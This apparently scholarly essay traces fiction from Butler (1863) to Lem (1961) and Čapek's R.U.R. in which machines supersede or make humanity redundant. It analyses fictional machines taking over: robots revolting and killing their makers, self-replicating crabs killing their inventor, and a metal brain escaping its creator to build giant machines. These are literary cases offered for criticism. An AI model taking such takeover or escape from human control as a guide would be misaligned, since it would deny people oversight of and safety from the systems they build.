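# Early science fiction about machines that make humanity redundant, and what Stanisław Lem's 1961 stories anticipated

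## What it means for machines to make humanity redundant

In "Lymphater's Formula", a 1961 short story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a mathematician builds an artificial mind that can know the world without senses. He realises that it does not need human beings and leaves them nothing further to contribute, so he destroys it. Years later, poor and ageing, he still checks each new issue of the scientific journals for signs that someone else has found his formula.

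Lem was working in a line of fiction that began about a century earlier and dealt with supersession, in which machines overtake the people who made them and replace humanity as the most capable beings on Earth, by whatever route. Redundancy is a narrower idea, which applies when nothing important to the course of events depends on humans any longer, whether or not anyone harms them. For example, if machines ran a port's docks, courts and hospitals so well that the town council's votes no longer changed anything, the townspeople would be redundant even if the council still met and everybody ate well.

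It helps to keep redundancy apart from some more familiar disasters. Suppose a machine wants land for solar panels and takes the last farms, and everyone starves. That is extinction. Suppose instead that it cannot yet build robots to dig ore, so it keeps people in the mines under guard. That is enslavement, and the miners are not redundant at all, because the machine depends on their work. Unemployment is more limited. A mill owner buys automatic looms and dismisses forty weavers, who lose their wages but can still vote and look for other work, while the owner goes on deciding what the looms make. (British employers call this "redundancy" too, which is a nuisance here.)

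Writers imagined machines superseding humanity in several ways. In a revolt, machines take power by force, usually after people have used them as servants. Dependence is slower, as people lose skill and purpose because machines do everything for them. Under guardianship, machines make the important decisions for humanity's own good. In succession, machines follow humans as the next stage of evolution, or of the history of mind. These can overlap, since guardianship may well make people dependent.

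Lem's machine is unusual in being indifferent to humans. It neither serves nor opposes them, because nothing about them matters to it. The literary scholar Krywak (2006) writes in *„Formuła Lymphatera” Stanisława Lema* that humanity does not get in the machine's way and that the machine does not need humanity for anything. The machine is also a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in every intellectual task.

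### Four questions

Four questions bring out the differences between such stories.

1. Is the machine more capable than people at everything?
2. Does it want anything from them?
3. Do people survive?
4. Do they still decide anything important?

The answer to the first question is no for the machine that needs miners, so it has to keep them. Lymphater's machine is superior in every respect and wants nothing. People are still alive when he switches it off, so the third answer is a guess about what would have followed. His despair is based on the fourth answer.

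The fourth question is the hardest to answer because what counts as "important" is a judgement. The people of the automated port still choose their friends and bring up their children. A reader who thinks those choices are the purpose of life will find the port less alarming than a reader who thinks people should govern themselves.

### Natural selection as Victorian readers met it

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. His argument starts from what any farmer knew, that animals of one kind differ slightly from each other and that the young tend to resemble their parents. Every species also produces more young than can survive to breed. Animals whose differences suit local conditions therefore leave more descendants, and the useful differences spread. Darwin argued that over a very long time this process turns one species into another. It resembles pigeon breeding,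 except that nobody in nature chooses which animals mate.

Darwin wrote almost nothing about human beings in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In 1863 the biologist Thomas Huxley set out the anatomical case that humans and apes are close relatives. If humans had come from earlier animals, something could also come after them. In a newspaper letter that same year, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would succeed humans.

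Evolution does not necessarily produce better creatures. A cave fish that loses its eyes has adapted as well as an ape that gains a larger brain. Many Victorians nevertheless saw evolution as a ladder with better creatures on each rung, and this view has lasted in fiction and criticism. Krywak reads Lem's story as one in which evolution has a goal, a more perfect mind, and uses man as its tool. Darwin's mechanism has no goals, so a story that makes machines our rightful heirs needs a further argument from outside biology.

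### Cybernetics and information theory

Writers could use natural selection to imagine machines improving, but it did not explain how a machine might think. For that, writers of the 1950s turned to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name from the Greek word for helmsman and made it famous with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

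The subject owed much to the war. A shell takes time to climb, so an anti-aircraft gun has to aim where the aircraft will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted guns to correct themselves by feedback. A device that uses feedback measures the difference between what it is doing and what it should be doing and adjusts accordingly, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Feedback can also fail if the correction is too strong or comes too late. The device overshoots, overcorrects and swings more and more wildly until it breaks. Engineers called this "hunting". In the talk *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, Ziemian (2025), a self-described amateur researcher, says that Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness produced the same behaviour in people. He pointed them to intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes as it reaches for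 something. The similarity suggested that the same mathematics could describe both a gun and a nervous system.

Another basic idea was homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady while conditions around it change. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine to imitate it, the Homeostat, which had only four linked units. When a disturbance pushed one unit outside its safe range, that unit changed its own connections at random until the whole system settled. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) calls the Homeostat the first practical success of cybernetics.

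Information theory arrived in the same year, in a paper by the American engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes. A fair coin can land in two ways, so learning the result gives one bit. Finding one card among thirty-two takes five bits, because five yes-or-no questions are enough: each halves the number of cards left. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the average is

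H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. The meaning of the message plays no part.

Physicists use a formula of the same shape for entropy, roughly the disorder of a system. Wiener treated information as the negative of entropy. Lem did the same in his philosophical book *Dialogi* (1957), where, as Ziemian quotes him, he called information the child of thermodynamics stood on its head. Lymphater had the same education, and in the story, which is included in the Spanish edition of Lem's collection *Máscara* (1996), he remembers that feedback, homeostasis and information as the opposite of entropy looked simple at first. Then the field became a mathematical swamp, and the engineers could hardly talk to the theorists.

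If brains and machines obey the same equations, machines might also be able to think, and this possibility appealed to fiction writers. But an equation that fits a trembling hand is not evidence that a machine can reason. Lem came to share some of this caution. In December 1971, introducing a new edition of *Dialogi*, he wrote that the computer had become an indispensable tool in many places but not man's equal partner.

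### Lem and cybernetics in Poland

Lem came to cybernetics early and by an unusual path. He was born in 1921 in Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine), and began studying medicine there in 1940. His family was Jewish and survived the German occupation on false papers, while he worked as a mechanic and welder. After the war the city passed to the Soviet Union and the family moved to Kraków. Lem finished his medical courses there but skipped the final examinations because he feared the army would make him a military doctor for life.

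Between 1948 and 1950 Lem attended a seminar on the study of science that Mieczysław Choynowski ran for junior staff at Kraków's Jagiellonian University. Choynowski had written to institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books. At the seminar Lem read Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and Majewski quotes him as saying that he learned English by working through it slowly with a dictionary.

Poland was then under Stalinist rule, and cybernetics was officially suspect. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 called it "a reactionary pseudoscience". People could still discuss it within limits. In 1954 a Polish philosophical journal printed a set of dialogues between a supporter of cybernetics and a Marxist critic, but the supporter ends up describing himself as an ex-follower. Lem later recalled a meeting about whether to publish *The Magellanic Cloud*, a novel for teenagers,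 where he was accused of smuggling in cybernetics under the made-up name "mechaneuristics". The book came out in 1955. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Lem, Stanisław*, it and his earlier novel *The Astronauts* (1951) suffer from the conventions of socialist realism, the optimistic style that communist governments expected of writers.

The political thaw of 1956 loosened censorship and changed the standing of cybernetics within a few years. The shift had begun slightly earlier in Moscow, where the main Soviet philosophical journal printed a defence of the field in the summer of 1955. Polish publishers brought out some short translations in 1957, Wiener's popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1960 and Ashby's textbook in 1961. A Polish Society of Cybernetics followed in 1962. Majewski argues that *Dialogi* was bound to be ignored in 1957 because its readers did not yet have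 the books they needed to follow it. By 1961, a curious reader could look up most of Lymphater's vocabulary in Polish.

It is less clear how far Lem belonged to this Polish movement. Majewski places him outside it, noting that his works never cite the Polish cyberneticists, but Ziemian says hardly anyone has looked for contacts after 1950. The missing citations are some evidence of what Lem thought worth acknowledging, but they don't rule out conversations with the cyberneticists.

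The thaw also made Lem productive. He wrote seventeen books between 1956 and 1968, four of which appeared in 1961. *Solaris* is about a planet with a living ocean that scientists cannot understand. In *Return from the Stars*, an astronaut comes home to a society that has removed danger and aggression from life. *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* follows an agent lost in a senseless military bureaucracy. The fourth book, *The Book of Robots*, is the collection in which "Lymphater's Formula" first appeared.

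### Why 1863 to the late 1960s

Stories about artificial servants are far older than 1863. Homer gave the god Hephaestus handmaidens made of gold. Henrickson (2020), reviewing the essay collection *AI Narratives*, cites two contributors who rank Homer's automata as artificial slaves, above an oar and below a person. The automata assist their masters and show no sign of replacing them. Butler's letter is a better starting point because it described a process, borrowed from Darwin, by which machines could surpass their makers.

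The end of the period is less clear. By the late 1960s, researchers had been using the term "artificial intelligence" for more than a decade, and the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) had shown a mass audience a talking, murderous computer. Later writers could borrow ideas about thinking machines from laboratories and films, so it is much harder to tell who thought of what first.

A story anticipates an idea if it states the idea before it became common or came true. It influences people if it changes what they later think or do. Dates are enough to establish anticipation, but showing influence requires evidence that the story reached the people in question. "Lymphater's Formula" may anticipate a good deal, but Antonia Lloyd-Jones's English translation, in Lem's *The Truth and Other Stories* (2021), came out sixty years after the original, so few British or American computer scientists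 of the 1960s are likely to have read it.

The evidence for Butler's influence is stronger. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the new automatic factories had made Butler's metaphor of rule by machines an urgent and literal problem. Wiener therefore knew Butler's idea, but we don't know which of Butler's texts he had in mind, and he might have worried just as much without them. His own fear at that point was mostly about work. He thought the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and the next would devalue the brain, at least for simpler and more routine tasks.

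Broader claims about influence are common and harder to assess. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, says that fiction has influenced science as much as science has influenced fiction. Her colleague Kanta Dihal gives the example of a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules he invented to keep his fictional robots safe. The reference shows that somebody involved in the report knew Asimov's stories, but the stories influenced the Navy in the full sense only if they also changed something it thought or did.

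## Machines as the next step in evolution

Samuel Butler wrote his letter about machines while running a sheep farm in New Zealand. He had sailed from England in 1859 and got hold of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. In late 1862 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his anonymous dialogue in which one character defends Darwin's theory and another attacks it. The same paper published the letter on machines, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863.

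Other writers had already put forward parts of the idea. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, quote Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator is awed by "machines making machines". They also quote the American botanist Asa Gray, who explained natural selection in 1860 by comparing it to boat building. Owners give an old boat a new rig or rudder, keep the changes that work and let the worst boats go out of use, until one early kind of boat has become several. Gray wanted to help readers understand Darwin, whereas Butler used much the same comparison to predict what would happen to machines.

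### The argument of 1863

In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler begins with how quickly machines had developed, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Animals and plants had changed far more slowly. Butler thought machines were a new kingdom of life, which had followed the animal kingdom as animals had followed plants.

Butler says that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People keep the designs that serve them best, build more of them and drop the rest. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thinks watches might one day replace clocks altogether, and clocks would then be extinct, like the early reptiles.

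Butler relies on self-regulation to explain how machines would become superior to humans, rather than just better than earlier machines. Steam engines of his time already had governors, spinning weights that closed a valve when the engine ran too fast. Butler expected people to keep adding such devices until machines had a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect has done for humans. He reasoned that since machines improve faster than we do, and we are the ones improving them, we will find ourselves the inferior race. He expected machines to surpass us in self-control as well as power, because they would have no greed, jealousy or guilty conscience.

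Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly. We would be to them what horses and dogs are to us, and would probably live better than we do now. He argued that people are kind to their domestic animals on the whole and depend on them, and that machines would depend on us in the same way. They could not eat us, but they would need us to feed and repair them, deliver their young and turn the dead ones into new machines. If humanity died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Britain would be if all their animals died and all foreign trade stopped.

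Butler's assurance that machines will treat us well is weak. He was a sheep farmer, so his claim that our eating meat has added to the happiness of animals is hard to take seriously. Horses benefited from being useful until tractors and cars replaced them, and then their numbers fell steeply. Butler says that machines will depend on us only until they develop reproductive organs, which he thought remote but possible. In his letter, machines supersede people without making them redundant, and the good treatment lasts only as long as machines depend on human work.

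Butler explains how comfortable we would be, then abruptly calls for war to the death. He says people should destroy every machine and return to the condition of the earliest humans. If anyone replies that this is impossible, he says, that proves our servitude has already begun. The answer is clever, but it would also imply that wheat rules people, because they could not give up farming without mass starvation.

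Butler's argument deserves an answer, even though it is hard to tell how serious he was. According to Taylor and Dorin, commentators disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

### What *Erewhon* added

Butler developed the idea most fully in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the mathematician Alan Turing later cited in a talk about thinking machines. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed its more advanced machinery, and he translates parts of "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded people to do this. In the second of the three chapters on the treatise (*The Machines—Continued* in the Standard Ebooks edition), its fictional author answers several objections that a reader of the 1863 letter might have made.

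One objection is that machines cannot reproduce. The Erewhonian author replies that red clover can't reproduce without a bumblebee's help, yet nobody says it has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' system. A critic might add that the machine that makes a thimble isn't a thimble, so it does not reproduce its own kind. But a butterfly doesn't directly produce butterflies either. It lays eggs, which can become caterpillars and then butterflies.

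Butler argues, more originally, that a steam engine resembles a city more than a single animal. Separate machines make each of its parts, and assembling them is another job, so the engine has many parents. He suggests that only certain machines may ever be fertile, just as most ants in a nest never breed.

*Erewhon* also has a better account of selection. Animals improve because they struggle with one another, but machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them by competing in business. Suppose two mills sell the same cloth and one installs a faster loom. The other has to buy the loom too, or lose its customers. Neither owner needs to care whether machines in general advance, and an owner who thinks they have advanced too far can refuse new ones only by going out of business. This explains, as the 1863 letter did not, how machines could keep improving even if many people would rather they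 didn't.

Another objection is that a machine is only a servant, and dies out as soon as it stops being useful. The Erewhonian author answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." He imagines people losing every machine at once, down to knives and clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. He predicts that nearly everyone would be dead in six weeks, and that the few survivors would be worse than monkeys within a year or two. He therefore stops demanding that people destroy every machine, and asks them to destroy only those they can do without.

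The Erewhonian author also argues that machines have begun to eat. A spade gets its power from the food the digger eats, and a horse-drawn plough from the horse's oats, but a steam engine burns its own fuel. People still have to mine the coal, ship it and shovel it in, and he counts them all as the machines' servants.

### Machines as human limbs

Butler had already argued for a different view in "Lucubratio Ebria", a letter that *The Press* printed in July 1865, where he described tools as additions to the human body. In his account, our ancestors added the plough, the spade and the ship to their limbs, natural selection preserved these new limbs, and we differ from our ancestors as a result. He therefore saw a better machine as making humans more capable, not as a rival species.

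The two views agree about most of the facts but disagree about where the organism ends. If what competes is a person with a spade, the spade evolves as part of us, much as a hand does. This works well for spades, which do nothing without a digger, but less well for a machine that can run unattended for a long time. Butler's remark about engines with stomachs of their own suggests that machines were becoming less like limbs.

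Butler left the question open. In "Lucubratio Ebria" he compared the problem to Siamese twins and wrote that "we cannot set either free without killing both." In *Erewhon* he gave the limb theory to a rival author, who worries that machines might make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that selection would stop acting on the human body, which would then degenerate.

### "Automata"

Butler's machines still needed people to build them. The English novelist S. Fowler Wright removed that dependence in "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* published in September 1929. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Wright, S Fowler* describes it as a trilogy of parables. *Radium-Age Robots* (Glenn, 2010) summarises the three episodes.

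The opening episode takes place in the present or the near future. A distinguished scientist, Dr Tilwin, tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over humanity's privileges and are already superior to people in certain ways. By the next episode, some time after the twentieth century, intelligent machines are everywhere and people have almost stopped having children. In the last episode, one of the few remaining humans is drawing a picture, which machines cannot do because it takes imagination. He doesn't finish it properly and is sentenced to death.

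In the story, the machines stop needing people to service them, then learn to reproduce and to design their own offspring. Humanity dies out. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, note that in Wright's account only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery and the conditions for making more could have prevented this. Butler had proposed the same remedy as a deliberate policy. Wright's narrator doubts that anyone could have seen the need for it, since people in the early twentieth century could no more imagine what was coming than an ape pulling branches together for shelter could imagine a cathedral.

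The humans in Wright's "Automata" disappear partly because they stop having children, and Glenn points out that Wright was a fierce critic of birth control. If people were dying out anyway, their extinction is weak evidence of what superior machines would do to a thriving population.

Evolution in Wright's story is closer to engineering than to natural selection, because once machines can design their offspring, they no longer need to wait for lucky accidents. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, nevertheless calls "Automata" the earliest pulp magazine story he knows of that explicitly focuses on how machines evolve over many ages. In 1879, George Eliot had already imagined unconscious machines replacing humanity, and John W. Campbell later treated the idea more hopefully in "The Last Evolution" (1932).

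### "Crabs on the Island"

Unlike Wright's machines, which decide what their descendants will be like, those in Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958) evolve without deciding anything. Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018).

An engineer called Cookling and the narrator, Bud, land on a hot, nearly bare island less than two miles across. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory. They spend three days spreading seven crates of iron, copper and zinc around the island. Then they unpack a metal crab that weighs about ten pounds and has a mirror on its back, which turns towards the sun.

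The crab uses the metal to build another crab, and soon both are building more. In Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021), a blog review that retells the plot, Cookling explains that the crabs are also a weapon. An army could release a few in enemy territory, where they would cut up tanks and guns to build more crabs. When Bud asks how anyone would stop the crabs from crossing back and doing the same to their own side, Cookling says they can work that out later.

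When the loose metal runs out, the crabs have to take it from one another, as Cookling planned. No crab is an exact copy of the one that built it, and he expects the fighting to produce a better crab than he could design himself. Some small, fast crabs do well at first, but they are light because they have no batteries, so they stop working at sunset and heavier crabs eat them in the dark.

Later the crabs chase Cookling, who has metal in his teeth, but ignore Bud. They kill Cookling, and before a ship rescues Bud he sees an enormous crab whose mouth takes up almost half its body.

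Cookling wanted a better weapon, but his experiment selected for crabs that were good at getting metal on a small island where nearly all of it was inside other crabs. The crabs best at this left the most copies, but they could still be useless against a tank. They could also be as dangerous to the army that released them as to its enemy, since nothing in the contest favoured crabs that could tell the two sides apart.

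By the end, the crabs have taken over only an island and are no cleverer than people. Dneprov's story is closer to Darwin than Butler's letter is, because its machines become better suited to their surroundings rather than progressing towards a superior race.

### Do machines vary, inherit and compete?

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how far selection changes a population in one generation:

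R = h² S

Here S is how far the parents' average exceeds the population's, h² is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and R is the improvement in the next generation's average. Suppose the jaws of the island's crabs average 10 centimetres and those of the crabs that reproduce average 12, so S is 2. If the young inherit half of the advantage, the next generation averages 11 centimetres. If they inherit none of it, the average stays at 10, however fiercely the crabs fight.

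Machines vary, because engineers keep trying out alternatives. Selection works on these planned differences as well as on the accidental ones found in nature, and planning ought to make progress faster. If so, much of the speed Butler admired came from the engineers, and it is not evidence that machines would keep up the pace without them.

Inheritance is a harder problem for Butler's argument, and the clover helps him less than he thought. A bee carries pollen that comes from the clover itself, while the instructions for building a steam engine come from people's drawings and experience. A defender of Butler could reply that designs have descendants even if engines don't. An engineer copies last year's drawing and alters one valve, and the next engineer copies the altered valve. That is real inheritance, but the designs are evolving rather than the engines, and people do all the copying.

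Machines need instructions they can copy if they are to inherit traits without human help. In 1833 the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed that machines could cast goods from moulds, including more machines and more moulds. His financial plan assumed that their number would grow tenfold every year. Taylor argues that moulds leave much less room for inherited changes than the scheme the mathematician John von Neumann devised over a century later. Von Neumann's machine follows coded instructions to build another machine, then copies the instructions and passes them on. An error in the copying can appear in every later generation.

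The economist Alfred Marshall came closer than Butler to stating the conditions under which machines could evolve. His paper "Ye Machine", from about 1867, imagines a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings find fuel most easily. Marshall read the paper to a discussion club in Cambridge, and it remained unpublished until 1994.

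Dneprov's story depends on the same point. If each crab copies its own body, a crab with no battery will build more crabs with no batteries, and selection can act on the difference. If every crab follows one fixed plan, the next generation will have batteries again and the fighting will change nothing. Careful workmanship can have the same effect. In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), a novel by the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy, six or seven machines together build each new one and check every part for faults. This would remove most of the accidents that natural selection needs, so the machines would have to improve by design instead.

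Machines also compete, through their buyers. One objection is that buyers choose what is useful to them, so competition should produce better and better servants, just as people have bred dogs for thousands of years and are in no danger of being ruled by them. The best reply is that a mill owner, as in the example of the two competing mills, buys whatever is profitable, which may not be good for humanity, and a machine that needs fewer workers is often more profitable. The market can therefore make machines less and less dependent on people without anyone intending it.

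I think this reply is right but limited, because a loom that runs without a weaver is still far from a machine that can govern people.

A self-regulating engine still stops when its owner stops paying for fuel, and the governor that holds it at a set speed does not choose that speed. For machines to go from independence to ruling, Butler needs self-regulation to grow into something like intellect. Selection could perhaps produce such an intellect, as it did in humans, but nothing in Darwin's theory guarantees it. Lem's Lymphater supplies the guarantee by supposing that evolution was aiming at a higher mind all along.

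### Does dependence on people block the conclusion?

Butler admitted in 1863 that machines could not reproduce without human help, but he argued that this dependence did not settle who was in charge, since people depend on cattle and still decide where the cattle live. "The Book of the Machines" in *Erewhon* adds that people could not safely stop looking after machines, because they would die out within six weeks if they lost them all, along with the knowledge to make more.

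But people, unlike cattle, can understand their position and agree to stop. If miners and stokers refused to work, Butler's machines would go cold within days. Competition makes such an agreement difficult, because any mill or country that kept its machines would gain an advantage over the rest. It is still possible, and the Erewhonians manage it in the novel, though they live cut off from the rest of the world.

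Machines might also stop depending on people, and Wright assumes that they do. Dneprov's crabs need nobody to run them once Cookling has released them, but they still depend on refined metal that people mined, smelted and carried to the island. When it runs out, the only metal left is in their own bodies, some food tins and a man's teeth. To live off ore, they would have to do the work of the mines and smelters as well. Butler's idea of collective reproduction makes the task larger, because if many machines help to make an engine, all of them have to run without people too.

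This condition is demanding but not contradictory. Until machines meet it, they will depend on human labour, so we won't be redundant, though we may not stay in charge and could become the well-kept domestic animals of Butler's letter. Once machines can mine, build and repair without us, the reason Butler gave for them to treat us kindly no longer applies.

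## Machines that take power by revolt

The robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* mine coal, run factories and fight wars, and eventually kill every human on Earth except one. Čapek, a Czech writer, published the play in 1920, and it reached the stage in 1921. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. It also helped make revolt the best-known way for machines to replace people. According to Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines*, almost all the robot stories that have lasted since then are about slave revolts.

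Revolt is in some ways the opposite of redundancy. Masters need their slaves, which is why a rebellion, or even a strike, does them so much damage. A revolt also begins at a particular time, gives people an enemy to fight, and can fail. The people of the automated port, whose council keeps voting to no effect, could become redundant without any single day marking the change and without anyone to fight.

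### The plot of *R.U.R.*

The play is set in a robot factory on an island. Old Rossum, a physiologist who wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, discovered a substance that behaves like living matter. He spent ten years using it to make a man, who lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted to make money. He redesigned the human body and left out whatever a worker could do without, such as feeling happy or wanting to play the piano. His robots are made of artificial flesh and look human, and the best of them last about twenty years.

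A robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half men for three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Busman, the business manager, says that any factory that doesn't buy robots will go under, the same pressure Butler described in *Erewhon*. Domin, the general manager, agrees that every worker in the world will lose his job, but he expects goods to become almost free within ten years, so that people can live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, replies that there was some virtue in toil.

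Ten years later, American workers have smashed the robots that replaced them, and other people have given the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments have since turned robots into soldiers and used them in many wars. Domin's wife, Helena, reads in a newspaper that another week has passed without a single birth.

Dr Gall, who runs the company's experiments, cannot tell Helena why. He says there are now so many robots that people are becoming superfluous. Universities have petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies and manufacturers keep ordering more robots. Nobody dares to propose stopping production altogether, because the public would stone anyone who did. Helena decides to stop it herself and burns both copies of Rossum's manuscript, which contains the formula for making robots.

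She is too late to prevent an uprising. The managers already know that robots abroad have organised, but that morning the mail boat arrives on time, and they drink to it because they think it proves that people are back in control. The boat carries only leaflets, in which the robots order one another to kill mankind, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work. Robots surround the house. Busman tries to buy them off with half a billion in banknotes and cheques, and dies when he touches the electric fence his colleagues set up. The robots kill everyone else except Alquist. Their leader, Radius, spares him because he works with his hands, as robots do.

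In the epilogue, a year later, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room for all the goods they have made. But they cannot make more robots. Eight million have died that year, and within twenty years none will be left. They beg Alquist for the formula, which he never knew. He then meets two unusual robots, Primus and a female robot also called Helena, and tests them by threatening to dissect one. Each offers to die in place of the other. Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

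### Redundant before the killing

Most people in the play are redundant before the uprising starts. Robots grow the food, keep the accounts and do the fighting. No children are being born, so humanity would have died out within a lifetime even if every robot had stayed obedient.

Čapek never explains the fall in births. A writer in Philosophy Now suggests that people languish without work and stop reproducing. John Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* suggests that people lose the ability to reproduce because they have become too much like their machines. Both readings make sense symbolically, but neither gives a good reason to expect that people who no longer had to work would stop having children everywhere at once. The play is therefore weak evidence that redundancy is fatal in itself.

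The four questions show how far Čapek's world is from complete redundancy. Robots are stronger and more skilful than people, and Gall gave Radius a better brain than a human one, but no robot can work out how to make another. Robots also want something from people. Radius wants to rule them, and the surviving robots later want the formula. Alquist is the only human who survives. Yet human decisions still matter after human labour has stopped mattering. Shareholders and governments decide how many robots to build until the uprising, and Helena alone settles the future of both robots and humans when she burns the formula.

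*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* compares Rossum's manuscript to the robots' DNA. Robots already do nearly all the work of making robots, much as Butler imagined machines reproducing collectively, and lack only the instructions in the manuscript. Butler thought that machines would look after people as long as they needed them, but Čapek's robots kill people while they still need them, apparently because they have not realised that they do. In a fuller translation that Jordan quotes, Radius announces that by taking the factory the robots have become "masters of everything". Domin had been counting on the robots to learn that they needed people and come begging. They do, but a year after they have killed the people who could have helped them.

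### Slaves and workers

In *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of *AI Narratives* (2020), Kanta Dihal compares the robot uprising to historical slave revolts. She argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who got one did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. Machines raise a moral problem only when they are given minds as well as muscles. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

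Much in the play supports this. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots to sweep the streets, Domin corrects her: the council bought them. To prove that his typist is a robot, he offers to have her cut open. He later says he wanted to turn mankind into an aristocracy living on "millions of mechanical slaves". When he thinks the revolt has failed, he plans to build a factory in every country, make robots of different colours and languages, and encourage them to hate one another, a method that slave owners and empires have used on people.

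The robots also have a precursor in the cotton industry. *Robots in Science Fiction* (Endersby, 2022) describes a self-acting spinning machine, nicknamed the "Iron Man", which mill owners installed to end strikes. The Scottish chemist Andrew Ure praised it in 1835 because he expected it to make workers docile. The machine had no wish for freedom or higher pay, and some owners hoped that their human workers would become more like it. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* soon after the Russian Revolution, and many reviewers took the play as an attack on Bolshevism. Endersby points out that the play portrays the shareholders who refuse to cut production no more favourably.

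The robots do not behave much like freed slaves, though. They do not ask for rest or wages, and they insist in their leaflet that work must not stop. Radius tells Helena that he wants no master, and then that he wants to be master over people. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, notices that this is where he first uses the word "I", which Czech speakers can usually leave out. She compares him with Hegel's master, who needs a living slave to recognise him as master. Radius kills everyone who could have given him that recognition.

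Dihal's moral argument is strongest for Radius, who trembles when Gall threatens him with the stamping mill, the machine that grinds up faulty robots. It is weaker for the ordinary robots of the first act, because if nothing matters to a robot, it is hard to say how slavery wrongs it. These robots feel practically no pain and don't mind being destroyed, and one of the managers asks what they would buy if they had wages.

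Čapek described the play differently. He told London's *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," and called this the comedy of science. Old Rossum stood for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century, and young Rossum for the modern scientist who cares only about production. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek felt critics were paying too much attention to the robots. According to the online guide *RUR*, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

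Čapek went further in a newspaper column of June 1935, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He had read about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, and he wanted to protest that his own robots were products of chemistry, not engineering. Although he did more than any other writer to popularise the robot uprising, he did not believe that a machine could rebel. The idea that machines could rebel or take the place of people filled him with "outright horror", and he thought it overvalued mechanics or insulted life.

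This column fits the plot, in which the robots rebel only after Gall has begun to make some of them more human. But it appeared fifteen years after the play, and authors can misjudge their own work.

### Does a revolt need hostility?

While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames himself. Three years earlier he had secretly changed the "irritability" of some robots, because Helena hoped that more humanlike robots would understand people better and not hate them. He now thinks these robots know they are superior and hate everything human. Busman blames the sheer number of robots, which he thinks were bound to become stronger than people one day. Gall had altered only a few hundred, about one in every million. A London reviewer in The Spectator (1923) traced the trouble instead to the pain nerves that Gall gave the robots to stop them damaging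 themselves.

Busman explains how the robots could win, but not why they would try. Millions of robots with no wishes of their own would carry on sweeping the streets. Gall's few hundred do want to revolt, and they may be enough, because the rest were built to obey and will follow anyone's orders. On this reading, the danger is that most of the robots are obedient, and their feelings hardly matter.

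Before the uprising in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Helena reads in a newspaper that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Nothing suggests that the soldiers were hostile to them. Without the robots' hostility, the play would have no uprising, but it would still have the unemployment, the massacres and the end of human births.

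The machine in Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (*Weird Tales*, 1926) has no grievance. Detmold, a professor of electrochemistry, builds a brain out of metal. Newspapers and students mock him, his university forces him out, and he carries on alone in a farmhouse in the West Virginia hills. He gives the brain eyes, an ear and flexible arms, and teaches it to read. It studies any scientific book but rejects fiction and poetry, and it never answers the messages he writes to it. It then succeeds at an experiment he had failed at.

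Detmold then falls ill and spends more than a month in hospital. When he returns, the brain has gone. He finds it in the hills, where it has built machines that extract metal from ordinary soil and assemble it into larger machines. Dneprov's crabs could not do this because they needed refined metal. The brain sprays Detmold with a gas that dissolves some of the bones in his hand. It then builds giants 300 feet tall. Detmold believes the brain has deliberately kept them too weak to rebel against it, whereas he was less careful with the brain. Finally, it prepares to destroy the nearby town of Stockton.

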